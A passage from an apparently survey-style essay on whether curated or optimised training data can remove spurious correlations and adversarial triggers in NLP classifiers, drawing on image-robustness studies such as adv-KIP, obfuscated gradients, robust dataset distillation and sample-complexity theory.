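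They compared two sets of edited examples. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a paragraph, and many words in the original questions were paired with the answer "yes" too often. The edits changed the answer a little under half the time, with a median sensitivity of 0.429 per word, and almost no word in the edited questions counted as an artifact. At that sensitivity, the formula above reduces a share of 60% to 51.4%. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Someone turning praise into criticism will probably replace "amazing" with "awful", so the new words match the new label just as the old words matched the old one.

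This comparison covers only two datasets, and the advice concerns the edited examples alone. If developers train on each original together with an edited version that has the opposite label, any word the editor left unchanged appears equally often with each label, and only the replaced words remain correlated with a label.

Edits also show how much a single word can matter, which a random sample of reviews almost never does because hardly any two reviews in it differ by a single word. Without such edits, a learning algorithm that favours simple rules can learn one in which "not" makes little difference. A pair of reviews that differ only in "not" and have opposite labels contradicts that rule.

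### Filtering out examples

Removing examples takes less work than editing them. One method, dataset cartography, selects "ambiguous" examples, those for which a model's confidence in the correct label keeps changing during training. Earlier work had found that models trained on only the ambiguous examples in SNLI performed better on unfamiliar data. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artifacts in these examples than in a random sample of SNLI of the same size, with reductions in both weak and extreme correlations. The sizes had to match because any smaller dataset looks cleaner on this test.

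They had reservations about filtering because it discards a whole example over one word. For a word as unevenly distributed across labels as "nobody", it could remove nearly every occurrence. A model would then have little chance to learn from SNLI that "nobody" can appear in an entailed hypothesis, and how it handles the word would depend largely on its pretraining.

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) used the *z*-test as a filter in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. Their algorithm builds a dataset in batches. Before each batch, it lists the features that most strongly predict each label in the data accepted so far, then rejects any new example that has both a listed feature and the label that feature predicts. The features included single words, word pairs, the length of the hypothesis and its overlap with the premise.

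To make up for the rejected examples, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI and used it to generate new ones. GPT-2 reproduced SNLI's artifacts so often that the filter would have removed about 85% of its output, and adding that output unfiltered would have made the artifacts stronger. The researchers had to train GPT-2 further to avoid the artifacts. The finished dataset had about 928,000 examples, compared with 549,000 in the original.

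A classifier trained on the debiased dataset got 82.82% of SNLI-hard right, up from 80.34%. SNLI-hard contains the test examples that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. On the ordinary SNLI test set, accuracy fell from 90.45% to 88.08%. Some of that fall is desirable, because the ordinary test set has the same artifacts as the original training set, so a model scores higher by using them. Wu and colleagues did not search for triggers, but they ran a collection of adversarial tests on models trained on a second inference dataset, and average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.4%.

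Data written by newer models also need filtering, but it doesn't remove the misleading patterns completely. *FinNLI* (2025) applied this filter to inference examples about finance, with hypotheses written by Meta's Llama. Llama's neutral hypotheses were full of "may" and "might", presumably because saying that something might happen easily avoids both entailment and contradiction. Filtering reduced the *z* of "might" from 56.75 to 25.82, still about five times the cut-off that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI.

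### Building a dataset from templates

Dataset builders can also keep artifacts out from the beginning. Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023), in *JAMP*, built a Japanese inference dataset about time by filling in templates. In one template, the premise and hypothesis both state that somebody achieved something within a certain period, but the periods can differ. If the premise gives six years and the hypothesis five, the label is "neutral". If the hypothesis gives the same period or a longer one, the label is "entailment". The label depends on how the two periods compare, so "five years" on its own doesn't indicate which label is correct.

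A program filled the gaps in each template with verbs and nouns from a dictionary of common combinations, and generated the same number of problems for each of the template's possible labels. Sugimoto and colleagues ran the *z*-test during generation and changed words or templates that failed. In the finished training set, only the word いた (*ita*) still counted as an artifact, and it was close to the cut-off. It is a past-tense verb form with several grammatical uses. An English dataset on the same subject had a great many such words.

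Developers can build a dataset with almost no single-word artifacts, at least for a narrow topic, but the resulting language is unnatural. Sugimoto and colleagues had to remove about 40% of the test sentences by hand, including one in which Charlie sucked ink. The sentences also share a few dozen underlying patterns, so a model could learn those patterns, which a test of single words would not detect.

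### When more sources add false cues

Adding data from elsewhere to offset one group of writers' peculiar habits can go wrong, as a study of chest X-rays shows. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect disease in images from four hospitals. They compared training on one hospital's images with training on those plus a second hospital's, and tested every model on patients from both. They divided these patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses.

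Pooling the images created a correlation between hospital and pneumonia that neither hospital's data contained. Pneumonia appeared in 6.82% of the images in one collection and 1.31% in another, so in the pooled data an image from the first was about five times as likely to show the disease. Hospitals are also easy to recognise. From a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in the middle of an X-ray, a network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. In 37 of the 47 bad cases, the pooled model did better on patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and worse on the rest, as one would expect if it relied on this cue.

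Compton and colleagues then balanced the pooled data by removing images, mostly of patients without the disease, until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. Balancing worked better than plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. It did harm in 26 of the 61 combinations where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it threw data away.

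The experiment used images and involved no triggers, but developers of text datasets pool sources too. If they combined mostly favourable film reviews with mostly angry phone reviews, "film" and "battery" would become artifacts even if neither word had been correlated with the label within its own source. The *z*-test would catch those two words, but it could miss a difference in style or format that no single word reveals.

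### Balancing too little and too much

Gardner and colleagues apply their standard to single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, objected that their reasoning doesn't stop there. If "amazing" is spurious because the context can reverse its meaning, so is "very good", and they give a training set of four phrases to show it:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
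| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model could get all four phrases right by learning what "not" means or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorised them would label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and would have no basis for labelling "good" alone. It would also have a two-word trigger, "very good", although every word in the data passes the test for artifacts.

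The natural response is to balance pairs of words as well. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the logical function XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal, to show where that leads. Neither input predicts the output alone, so a dataset of the four possible cases is balanced for single symbols. To balance the pairs too, one has to add a copy of each case with the opposite label:

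| Input | Original label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the longest document in a dataset has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words across the labels makes each complete text equally likely to have any label. Such a dataset would be free of triggers that exploit correlations in it, but a model could no more learn to classify text from it than from a dataset with every review labelled "positive".

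Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough to learn from, so the "lost battle" in their subtitle goes further than their argument. They show that balancing combinations up to some fixed length guarantees nothing, and that balancing all of them is useless. But the four phrases fit both the right rule and the wrong one, and which rule a model learns depends on the algorithm and on what the model learned in pretraining. A model that understood "not" before it saw the phrases might never memorise the pairs.

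They also point to datasets built by filtering out examples that were easy for a model. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense made this way, the best accuracy rose from 47% at release to 93%. They take such gains as a sign that larger models find ever subtler correlations. But the larger models could equally have understood more, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

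### Correlations worth keeping

They also argue that removing every correlation would be a bad idea even if it were possible. People leave most of the context unsaid, and readers fill it in with whatever is usually true. For example, most people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on data where recipients were happy and unhappy equally often would have no basis for a sensible guess when a text doesn't say how the recipient felt.

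This objection is serious for ordinary users. If the unwanted behaviour is giving the wrong label, the trigger rate is the error rate on natural input. If nine in ten users who write "amazing" mean it as praise, a classifier that relies on the word will usually be right, and unlearning the connection may cause more mistakes than it prevents. Going by Wu and colleagues' results, balancing would have raised errors from 9.55% to 11.92% of inputs if users wrote like the people who wrote SNLI, but lowered them from 19.66% to 17.18% if users' texts resembled SNLI-hard. Whether balancing lowers the trigger rate therefore depends on how similar users' texts are to the developers' original data.

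Relying on what is usually true also has drawbacks. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The classifier answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, and the words that influenced it most included "great" or "surprise". They would prefer models that can decline to answer or ask for more information, and training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think developers should try to remove. That would cover Rogers's example of the classifier that prejudges football fans.

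They also accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and often helps models handle new data, but they deny that it could ever remove every such correlation.

### Which words ought to matter

The dispute is partly about what "spurious" means. Schwartz and Stanovsky list Rogers among those who use the word for a feature that correlates with a label for no apparent reason, such as "cat" with the label "contradiction". By that definition, "amazing" is not spurious in a film review, and following Rogers's advice would require much less than meeting the standard of Gardner and colleagues.

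*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) made the distinction precise with a toy language of restaurant comments like "the pizza was delicious". If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a comment does not change whether the comment is favourable. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) had already named the corresponding requirement for models. A model is counterfactually invariant to part of a text if changing that part does not change the model's predictions.

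Eisenstein showed that a word can correlate with the label without affecting it, as "pizza" does, or affect the label without correlating with it. "Wasn't", for example, reverses the meaning of any comment it appears in, but is uncorrelated with the label if favourable and unfavourable comments use it equally often. In this toy language, the verb and the adjective are both uncorrelated with the label only if "was" and "wasn't" each appear in exactly half of the favourable comments and half of the unfavourable ones. A richer grammar adds more such conditions, so natural text will almost never meet them all. He concluded that curators should concentrate on words that predict the label without affecting it, and that these can be identified only from knowledge of the task, not by any statistical test on the dataset.

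Whether a dataset is free of triggers depends on what happens when someone adds words to a text. Balancing only controls how often words and labels occur together, so a perfectly balanced dataset can still produce a model that reacts badly to added words, as the four phrases showed.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested how well balancing works for different kinds of feature. They measure a feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would give that text the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so they call it irrelevant. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, because its effect depends on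 the rest of the sentence.

Joshi and colleagues tested an irrelevant feature and a necessary one in an inference dataset. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some examples. The necessary one was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. They made each label equally common among examples with and without the feature, then trained a model on one of these groups and tested it on the other. The choice of training group made little difference for "!!" but a large difference for word overlap. Models trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes vocabulary, while inferring that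 someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes some geography.

Triggers include features of both kinds. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so a model should ignore it, and balancing the data might teach it to if anyone knew in advance which strings to balance. "Nobody" does affect what follows from a caption, so a model has to learn how the word combines with others. Joshi and colleagues think balanced data may not be enough for that without more examples of the rare combinations, or a larger model.

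### Tests with triggers

The direct test would be to train a model on the original dataset and search for triggers, then train the same kind of model on a balanced version and search again. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

The closest study is a small one by Verma and Agarwal (2024), *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*. They found one-word triggers for SNLI on an older model and put them in front of hypotheses given to ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model fine-tuned on SNLI. They then trained it further on 6,000 SNLI examples, half of which had a trigger added in front but kept their correct label. They report that the triggers were spread evenly over the three labels, so this is a form of balancing, but only for the chosen words. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

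| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, no trigger | 90.23 | 86.70 | 91.06 |
| Before, with triggers | 25.78 | 25.76 | 83.63 |
| After, no trigger | 88.92 | 84.81 | 91.16 |
| After, with triggers | 90.13 | 87.53 | 91.96 |

Retraining with three thousand altered examples, very few compared with SNLI's half a million, made these triggers harmless and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points. This is good evidence that a known trigger is easy to remove by changing the data. But Verma and Agarwal tested the retrained model with triggers from the same search, and they don't report running a new search, as an attacker would.

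The retrained model may also have learned to disregard a first word that doesn't fit the sentence, rather than learning what "nobody" means. Before retraining, even a randomly chosen word in front of the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 71.20%, so part of the model's weakness was to any stray word in that position. Disregarding such words would stop all one-word triggers there, but perhaps not a trigger placed at the end, or one of three words.

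Arockiaraj and colleagues had less success with adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels. It raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48% in their sentiment task. Some of their triggers change the meaning of a review, so full recovery may not have been possible or even desirable.

A proper experiment would train models on three datasets of equal size: the original SNLI, a random sample with its artifacts intact, and a balanced version. The experimenter would cut the two larger sets down to the size of the sample, because a smaller dataset could change a model's weaknesses on its own. They would then search every model afresh for triggers of one, three and ten words, using several random seeds, and test the triggers on the same held-out examples.

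The earlier results suggest that "nobody", "cats" and "sleeping" should lose most of their effect, which seems to come from their correlation with "contradiction". Ordinary users also type these words, so triggers like these matter most for the trigger rate. Longer triggers would probably survive in larger numbers, because word statistics left most of their success unexplained in the contract and SQuAD experiments. An attacker who found "nobody" useless could switch to those longer triggers.

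## Datasets altered so that ordinary training gives a robust model

Balancing requires somebody to decide which words or phrases should stop predicting the label, and an attacker can use patterns that nobody thought to list. A more direct approach instead uses an optimiser to alter the training examples little by little until a model trained on them in the ordinary way resists attack. This is the most literal attempt at the kind of dataset Rogers had doubts about, since only the data change. The best-known attempts used images.

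Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, compared this idea with adversarial training by writing each as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E<sub>(x,y)∼P</sub> [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

and the alternative looks for

min over *D* of E<sub>(x,y)∼P</sub> [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; *D*), y) ]

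Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, δ a change made by the attacker and Δ the set of changes allowed. In both problems the attacker picks the change that raises the loss L the most, and the defender tries to keep that worst loss low. In adversarial training the defender adjusts θ, the numbers inside the model, while in the second problem the defender can only alter the dataset *D*, and ordinary training then determines θ. A dataset that brought the worst loss in the second problem close to zero would settle Rogers's doubt for that learning method and that set of changes.

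### Small changes to an image

Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the model receives 3,072 numbers. The attacker changes these numbers slightly, within a limit called ε.

The limit on the attacker's changes can apply to each colour value separately, so a limit of 8/255 means that no value moves by more than eight of the 255 steps between its lowest and highest setting. The limit can also apply to the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1, a total length of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values moves each by about 0.009, or a little over two steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attacker has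 changed them within the limit.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back within the limit if it has exceeded it, and repeats.

In these attacks, the attacker computes a new change for every image, whereas a trigger is one string for all inputs. A model that resists every individual change of a given size also resists any universal pattern of that size, so in this respect the goal is stricter than freedom from triggers. But the size limit makes the defender's task easier, because it more or less guarantees that a cat still looks like a cat and keeps the attacked image close to the original. This kind of limit doesn't carry over to text, where a word such as "nobody" is either inserted or left out. Success with images would therefore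 show that robustness can come from data, but not that a text dataset could protect a model against a trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

### Copying features from a robust model

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the best-known case that the data are to blame. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

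E [ *y* · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the attacker's worst change:

E [ min over δ in Δ of *y* · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not. If many useful features are fragile, the model will rely on them and an attacker can reverse them. Two models trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features, which would explain why attacks transfer between models.

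If that account is right, ordinary training should give a more robust model once the fragile features are removed from the data. Nobody can list such features for photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues first trained a model adversarially, which made it ignore most of them. The model's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, from which the last layer computes the class. For each training image, such as a picture of a dog, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps so that the model's list for it nearly matched the list for the dog. They then labelled the adjusted image "dog".

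The features that the robust model uses now point to "dog". Any other feature should be left over from the random starting image, which was as likely to show a truck as anything else, so it should not predict the label. (This assumes that adjusting the pixels leaves those other features alone, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly.)

They then used ordinary training to fit new models to the altered images and tested them on the original test photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with limits on the total length of the change.

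| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, on the "robust" images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

As a control, they built a dataset by the same procedure from an ordinary model instead of a robust one. A model trained on this dataset had 87.68% accuracy without an attack and 0.0% under an attack of size 0.5, so the procedure alone does not produce robustness.

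At face value, the result supports Rogers, because changing only the data raised robust accuracy from zero to about a fifth. But the model trained on the altered dataset was less than a third as robust as the model used to build that dataset. Making the dataset also requires an adversarially trained model, so it could save other people work but could not replace adversarial training altogether.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, most of the labels looked wrong. A new model trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the original test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The tiny, fragile patterns that attackers exploit must therefore carry useful information about what real photographs show. Schwartz and Stanovsky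 similarly objected to balancing text because removing a pattern that could mislead the model can also remove useful information. Ordinary training on the "robust" images lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs by nearly ten points, as the table shows.

### Optimising the dataset directly

Tsilivis and colleagues wanted a method that did not start from a robust model. The obstacle is that the trained model depends on the data through thousands of training steps, so it is hard to compute how a changed pixel in one training image would affect the final model. They got round this with kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images. With training images *X*, labels *Y* and a similarity function *K*, the prediction is

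f(x) = K(x, *X*)ᵀ K(*X*, *X*)<sup>−1</sup> *Y*

This formula gives the trained model in one step, so one can differentiate it with respect to the training images. It uses a similarity function called the neural tangent kernel, which describes how extremely wide neural networks behave when they learn slowly. The hope was that data optimised for the formula would also suit real networks.

Their algorithm, adv-KIP, works as follows:

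1. Draw a set of training images to be altered, for example 40,000 of them.
2. Draw another batch from the original training data to stand in for test images.
3. Attack that batch with PGD, using the model that the formula gives for the current training images.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked batch, and change the pixels of the training images (and optionally their labels) slightly to reduce it.
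5. Repeat from step 2 until robust accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kernel regression on the original images got 98.46% of test digits right without an attack and 0.07% under PGD. On images altered by adv-KIP, it got 97.67% and 42.94% right. The altered digits still looked much like the originals. With another similarity function, based on networks designed for images, only 5,000 altered digits gave a robust accuracy of 76.62%.

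The altered data seemed to work even better for real neural networks, and in some cases beat adversarial training under the PGD attack. Tsilivis and colleagues then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

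| Images | Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary, on adv-KIP data | 98.15 | 97.17 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.11 | 95.82 | 88.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, on adv-KIP data | 72.10 | 67.03 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

The apparent robustness had vanished completely, while the adversarially trained networks kept most of theirs.

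### Why the gradient attacks failed

The networks trained on adv-KIP data were overconfident, which gave them obfuscated gradients. Gradient-based attacks fail on such networks, but other attacks can still succeed.

A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 5 points, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.0067. The gradient that PGD follows is proportional to that probability. Multiplying both scores by ten changes none of the model's answers, and the same altered pixels would still fool it. But the correct class now leads by 50, so the wrong class has a probability of about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup> and the gradient is almost zero. PGD may then fail to find a useful direction, even when a small change to the image would fool the model.

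Tsilivis and colleagues found this pattern in their networks, which were extremely confident about nearly every test image. During training, the gradients shrank towards zero on images the network classified correctly and grew on those it got wrong. On CIFAR-10, the small network kept 66.33% accuracy against the part of AutoAttack that uses the same kind of loss as PGD. Another part follows the gradients of a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by ten, and it reduced accuracy to 0.00%. The part that uses no gradients reduced it to 0.03%. It is therefore slightly too broad to say that gradient attacks failed, since one with a better-chosen loss succeeded completely.

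Step 4 rewards any dataset that keeps the loss low after a PGD attack, whether it removes the weakness or only makes PGD ineffective, and the second kind was presumably easier to find. When Tsilivis and colleagues reran adv-KIP with the other kind of loss in step 3, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 0% and about 2%. They left open why optimising the data with gradients gives false robustness when optimising the model with gradients gives real robustness.

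Researchers already knew of obfuscated gradients, but mostly from defences that added randomness or abrupt steps to the model itself. Here, altered training data alone produced them. If a gradient search stops finding triggers after someone curates a dataset, they would therefore need to rule out obfuscated gradients before concluding that the triggers are gone. Obfuscated gradients may also explain why Meade and colleagues' searches against Meta's chat model were slow and erratic.

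### The 2019 dataset under stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues tested their models with PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried another loss. Robust accuracy at 0.25 levelled off at about 48%, but both attacks use gradients.

Tsilivis and colleagues rebuilt the dataset the same way, but from a model trained against attacks with a per-pixel limit, and trained four kinds of network on it. Against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the small convolutional network had 52.91% accuracy under PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack, where none of the four exceeded 0.40%. They also tested the version that Ilyas and colleagues had published. Against changes with a total length of about 0.5, the four networks had between 0.19% and 6.94% accuracy, compared with the 21.85% reported in 2019. They wrote that this overturned a long-standing claim.

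That verdict is too harsh for smaller changes. At a limit of about 0.25, the same networks kept between 7% and 26% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 48% reported in 2019. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that Tsilivis and colleagues had also trained without the usual data augmentation, in which a network sees randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, and that this can make a large difference. When they tested such a dataset themselves, at a limit of 4/255, accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, so a little of the robustness was real in their setting. A replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) found 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for ordinary training on the "robust" images and 61.6% for adversarial training, even though it used only a form of PGD.

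Li, Wang and colleagues also changed the learning method. They trained models on the "robust" images with methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then added a simple classifier. With the worst of these methods, robust accuracy was 0.23%. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between models that had learned by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. The two-by-two experiment on data and architecture doesn't test the effect of the learning method. If text behaves similarly, a dataset might resist triggers under one learning method but not another, and a curator who publishes it can't control which method other people use.

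### A dataset that kept some robustness

The best results against strong attacks come from *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022). Its method has three levels: train a classifier on the altered images, use that classifier to attack the original training images, then change the altered images to reduce the classifier's loss on the attacked ones. This is close to adv-KIP, but with a neural network in place of the kernel formula. The whole training run could not be stored in memory, so the method approximates the classifier's training with a single step each time.

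They also proved that a robust dataset exists for a simplified classification problem. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals *y* with probability *p*, and *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ*y* and variance 1, where μ is small. The linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

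With 10,000 weak features and μ = 0.04, each weak feature is almost useless alone. But their average has a mean of 0.04*y* and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the label. Ordinary training therefore gives the weak features most of the influence, and the classifier is more than 99% accurate. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 can move the average from 0.04*y* to −0.04*y*, which makes the classifier almost always wrong.

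The remedy is to replace every weak feature in the training data with the constant 1. A constant carries no information about the label, so ordinary training gives it no weight, and the classifier uses only the strong feature. An attacker limited to shifts smaller than 1 can't change that feature's sign. With *p* = 0.97, accuracy is 97% with or without such an attack, about two points below the ordinary accuracy of a classifier trained on the original data.

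This is a positive answer to a version of the question, with the learning method, unwanted behaviour and allowed inputs all stated. It depends on the strong feature, though. The simplified world contains one feature that is both very accurate and out of the attacker's reach, and it sits in a place of its own where the defender can leave it untouched. In text, the meaning of a sentence would have to play that part, and no column in a dataset holds the meaning. The proof is also about the best possible dataset, so it doesn't guarantee that an algorithm using single-step approximations will find it. (General theorems about when robust classifiers exist, and how much data they need, are a separate matter.)

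Wu, Li and colleagues used AutoAttack in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so obfuscated gradients are unlikely to explain the robustness they measured. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 6.28 | 0.02 |
| Dataset of Ilyas and colleagues | 36.36 | 14.56 |
| Attacked copies of the originals | 48.21 | 17.86 |
| Optimised dataset | 54.74 | 26.79 |

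Accuracy without an attack was about 86% for the optimised dataset and 93% for the original. The attacks were of strong types but could make only small changes, of at most 4/255, which is half the size at which adv-KIP had collapsed. In the tests by Tsilivis and colleagues, adversarially trained networks kept between 19% and 35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The optimised dataset therefore achieved roughly the same accuracy against changes half as large, though the comparison is loose because the networks differ. Wu, Li and colleagues did not compare their dataset with adversarial training, on the grounds that their benchmark takes a dataset and adversarial training produces a classifier.

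For ordinary training, they fine-tuned a classifier already trained on natural images, so the results don't show what a new network would learn from the altered images alone. This may partly explain why the dataset of Ilyas and colleagues did better in these tests, with 14.56% at 4/255, than in the tests by Tsilivis and colleagues, where no network trained on it from scratch kept more than 4.65%.

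The third row of the table is perhaps the most useful to a curator. Its images are the originals after an attack on an ordinary classifier, and they produced most of the improvement without any optimisation of the dataset. The choice of classifier matters a lot, because images made by attacking a robust classifier gave only 10.51% at 2/255.

One argument for optimised datasets is that they save training time. On a single graphics processor, making the optimised CIFAR-10 dataset took about two hours and fine-tuning on it took at most ten minutes, while Wu, Li and colleagues put adversarial training at more than a day. One group could make the dataset, and everyone else could then train on it quickly.

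### Robust datasets of a few hundred images

Later work mostly combines robustness with dataset distillation, which compresses a large dataset into a small set of artificial examples. Tsilivis and colleagues found that models trained on datasets distilled only for ordinary accuracy had almost no robust accuracy. A survey, *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), described adversarial robustness as relatively underexplored in the field. It also reported a benchmark study in which very small distilled datasets sometimes gave more robust models than the full data did, and robustness fell as the number of images per class rose.

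*Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that imitates the course of adversarial training rather than its end result. The method records a network's successive states during adversarial training, smooths the path they form, and shapes artificial images so that ordinary training on them follows a similar path. The paper reports improved robustness without adversarial training by the end user. As with the 2019 dataset, whoever makes the images still has to train adversarially.

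*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the images closest to being misclassified. An image's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and its robust margin is the smallest margin an attacker can produce within the limit. If the robust margin is negative, the attack succeeds. The method estimates the robust margin of each artificial image and works on the smallest ones first. It also pulls each image and its attacked copy together in the network's internal representation, and pushes images of other classes away.

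With 50 artificial images per class of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.73% without an attack and 27.04% under a PGD attack limited to 2/255. ROME, the previous robust method used for comparison, scored 60.21% and 20.90%. With ten images per class, the new method's accuracy fell to 48.31% without an attack but rose slightly to 29.12% under PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, robust accuracy with 50 images per class was 4.92%. These results improve on earlier distilled datasets, but the models trained on 50 images per class still lose more than half of their accuracy at a quarter of the usual 8/255 limit.

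### What a text version would need

All of these methods rely on the fact that a slightly changed image is still an image. Words can't be changed slightly in the same way, because there is nothing halfway between "nobody" and "somebody". An optimiser could instead adjust the vectors that represent the words, but a curator could no longer read the result, and a model with different word vectors could not use it. The optimiser could also choose among whole rewritten sentences, which would keep the dataset readable, but it would then lack the kind of gradient that adv-KIP uses to change each pixel.

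The attacker's part, step 3 of adv-KIP, would also have to change, becoming a search for one string that works across a whole batch of texts. The optimiser would have to repeat that search as the dataset changed. If the search were narrow and used little compute, the optimiser might again produce a dataset in which the search fails to find triggers that are still there.

False robustness is easier to check for in text, because attackers of SNLI models don't need gradients. They can take words like "nobody" from word counts or reuse triggers found on another model. If a gradient search found no triggers for a model trained on the altered text, but adding "nobody" still changed its predictions from entailment to contradiction, the robustness would be false.

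## What theory says about a dataset without triggers

A theorem can cover every dataset of a certain kind, which no experiment can do. Its usefulness to a curator depends on its assumptions. If robustness fails because there are too few examples, a curator can collect more, but if the task allows no robust classifier, no dataset will produce one. The theorems must also require accuracy, because otherwise a dataset balanced until a model can learn nothing from it would count as a solution.

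Most of this theory comes from work on images and assumes the same kind of size-limited attack as the CIFAR-10 experiments, so it applies to text only by analogy.

### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples a learner needs for ordinary accuracy with the number it needs for robust accuracy. Their main model has two classes and inputs of *d* numbers. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

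x = *y*θ + σg

Here θ is a vector of length √d that the learner does not know, and g is *d* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One class is scattered around θ and the other around −θ. The noise level σ can be as high as a small constant times *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, so when *d* is large, any single coordinate of x is very weak evidence of the label.

One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a weight vector *w* = θ + σg. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds the results and takes the sign. The contributions of θ add up to *d*. The random contributions mostly cancel, leaving about σ²√d, a small fraction of *d* at the permitted noise level. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the error is at most 1% with high probability.

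An attacker who can shift every number by up to ε can choose each shift to push the sum the wrong way. The shifts then don't cancel, and the damage is roughly εσ*d*, which exceeds the signal for a fixed ε and a large *d*. Averaging *n* examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n and the damage to about εσ*d*/√n. The damage drops below the signal, *d*, once *n* is larger than ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d here, that threshold is a constant times ε²√d.

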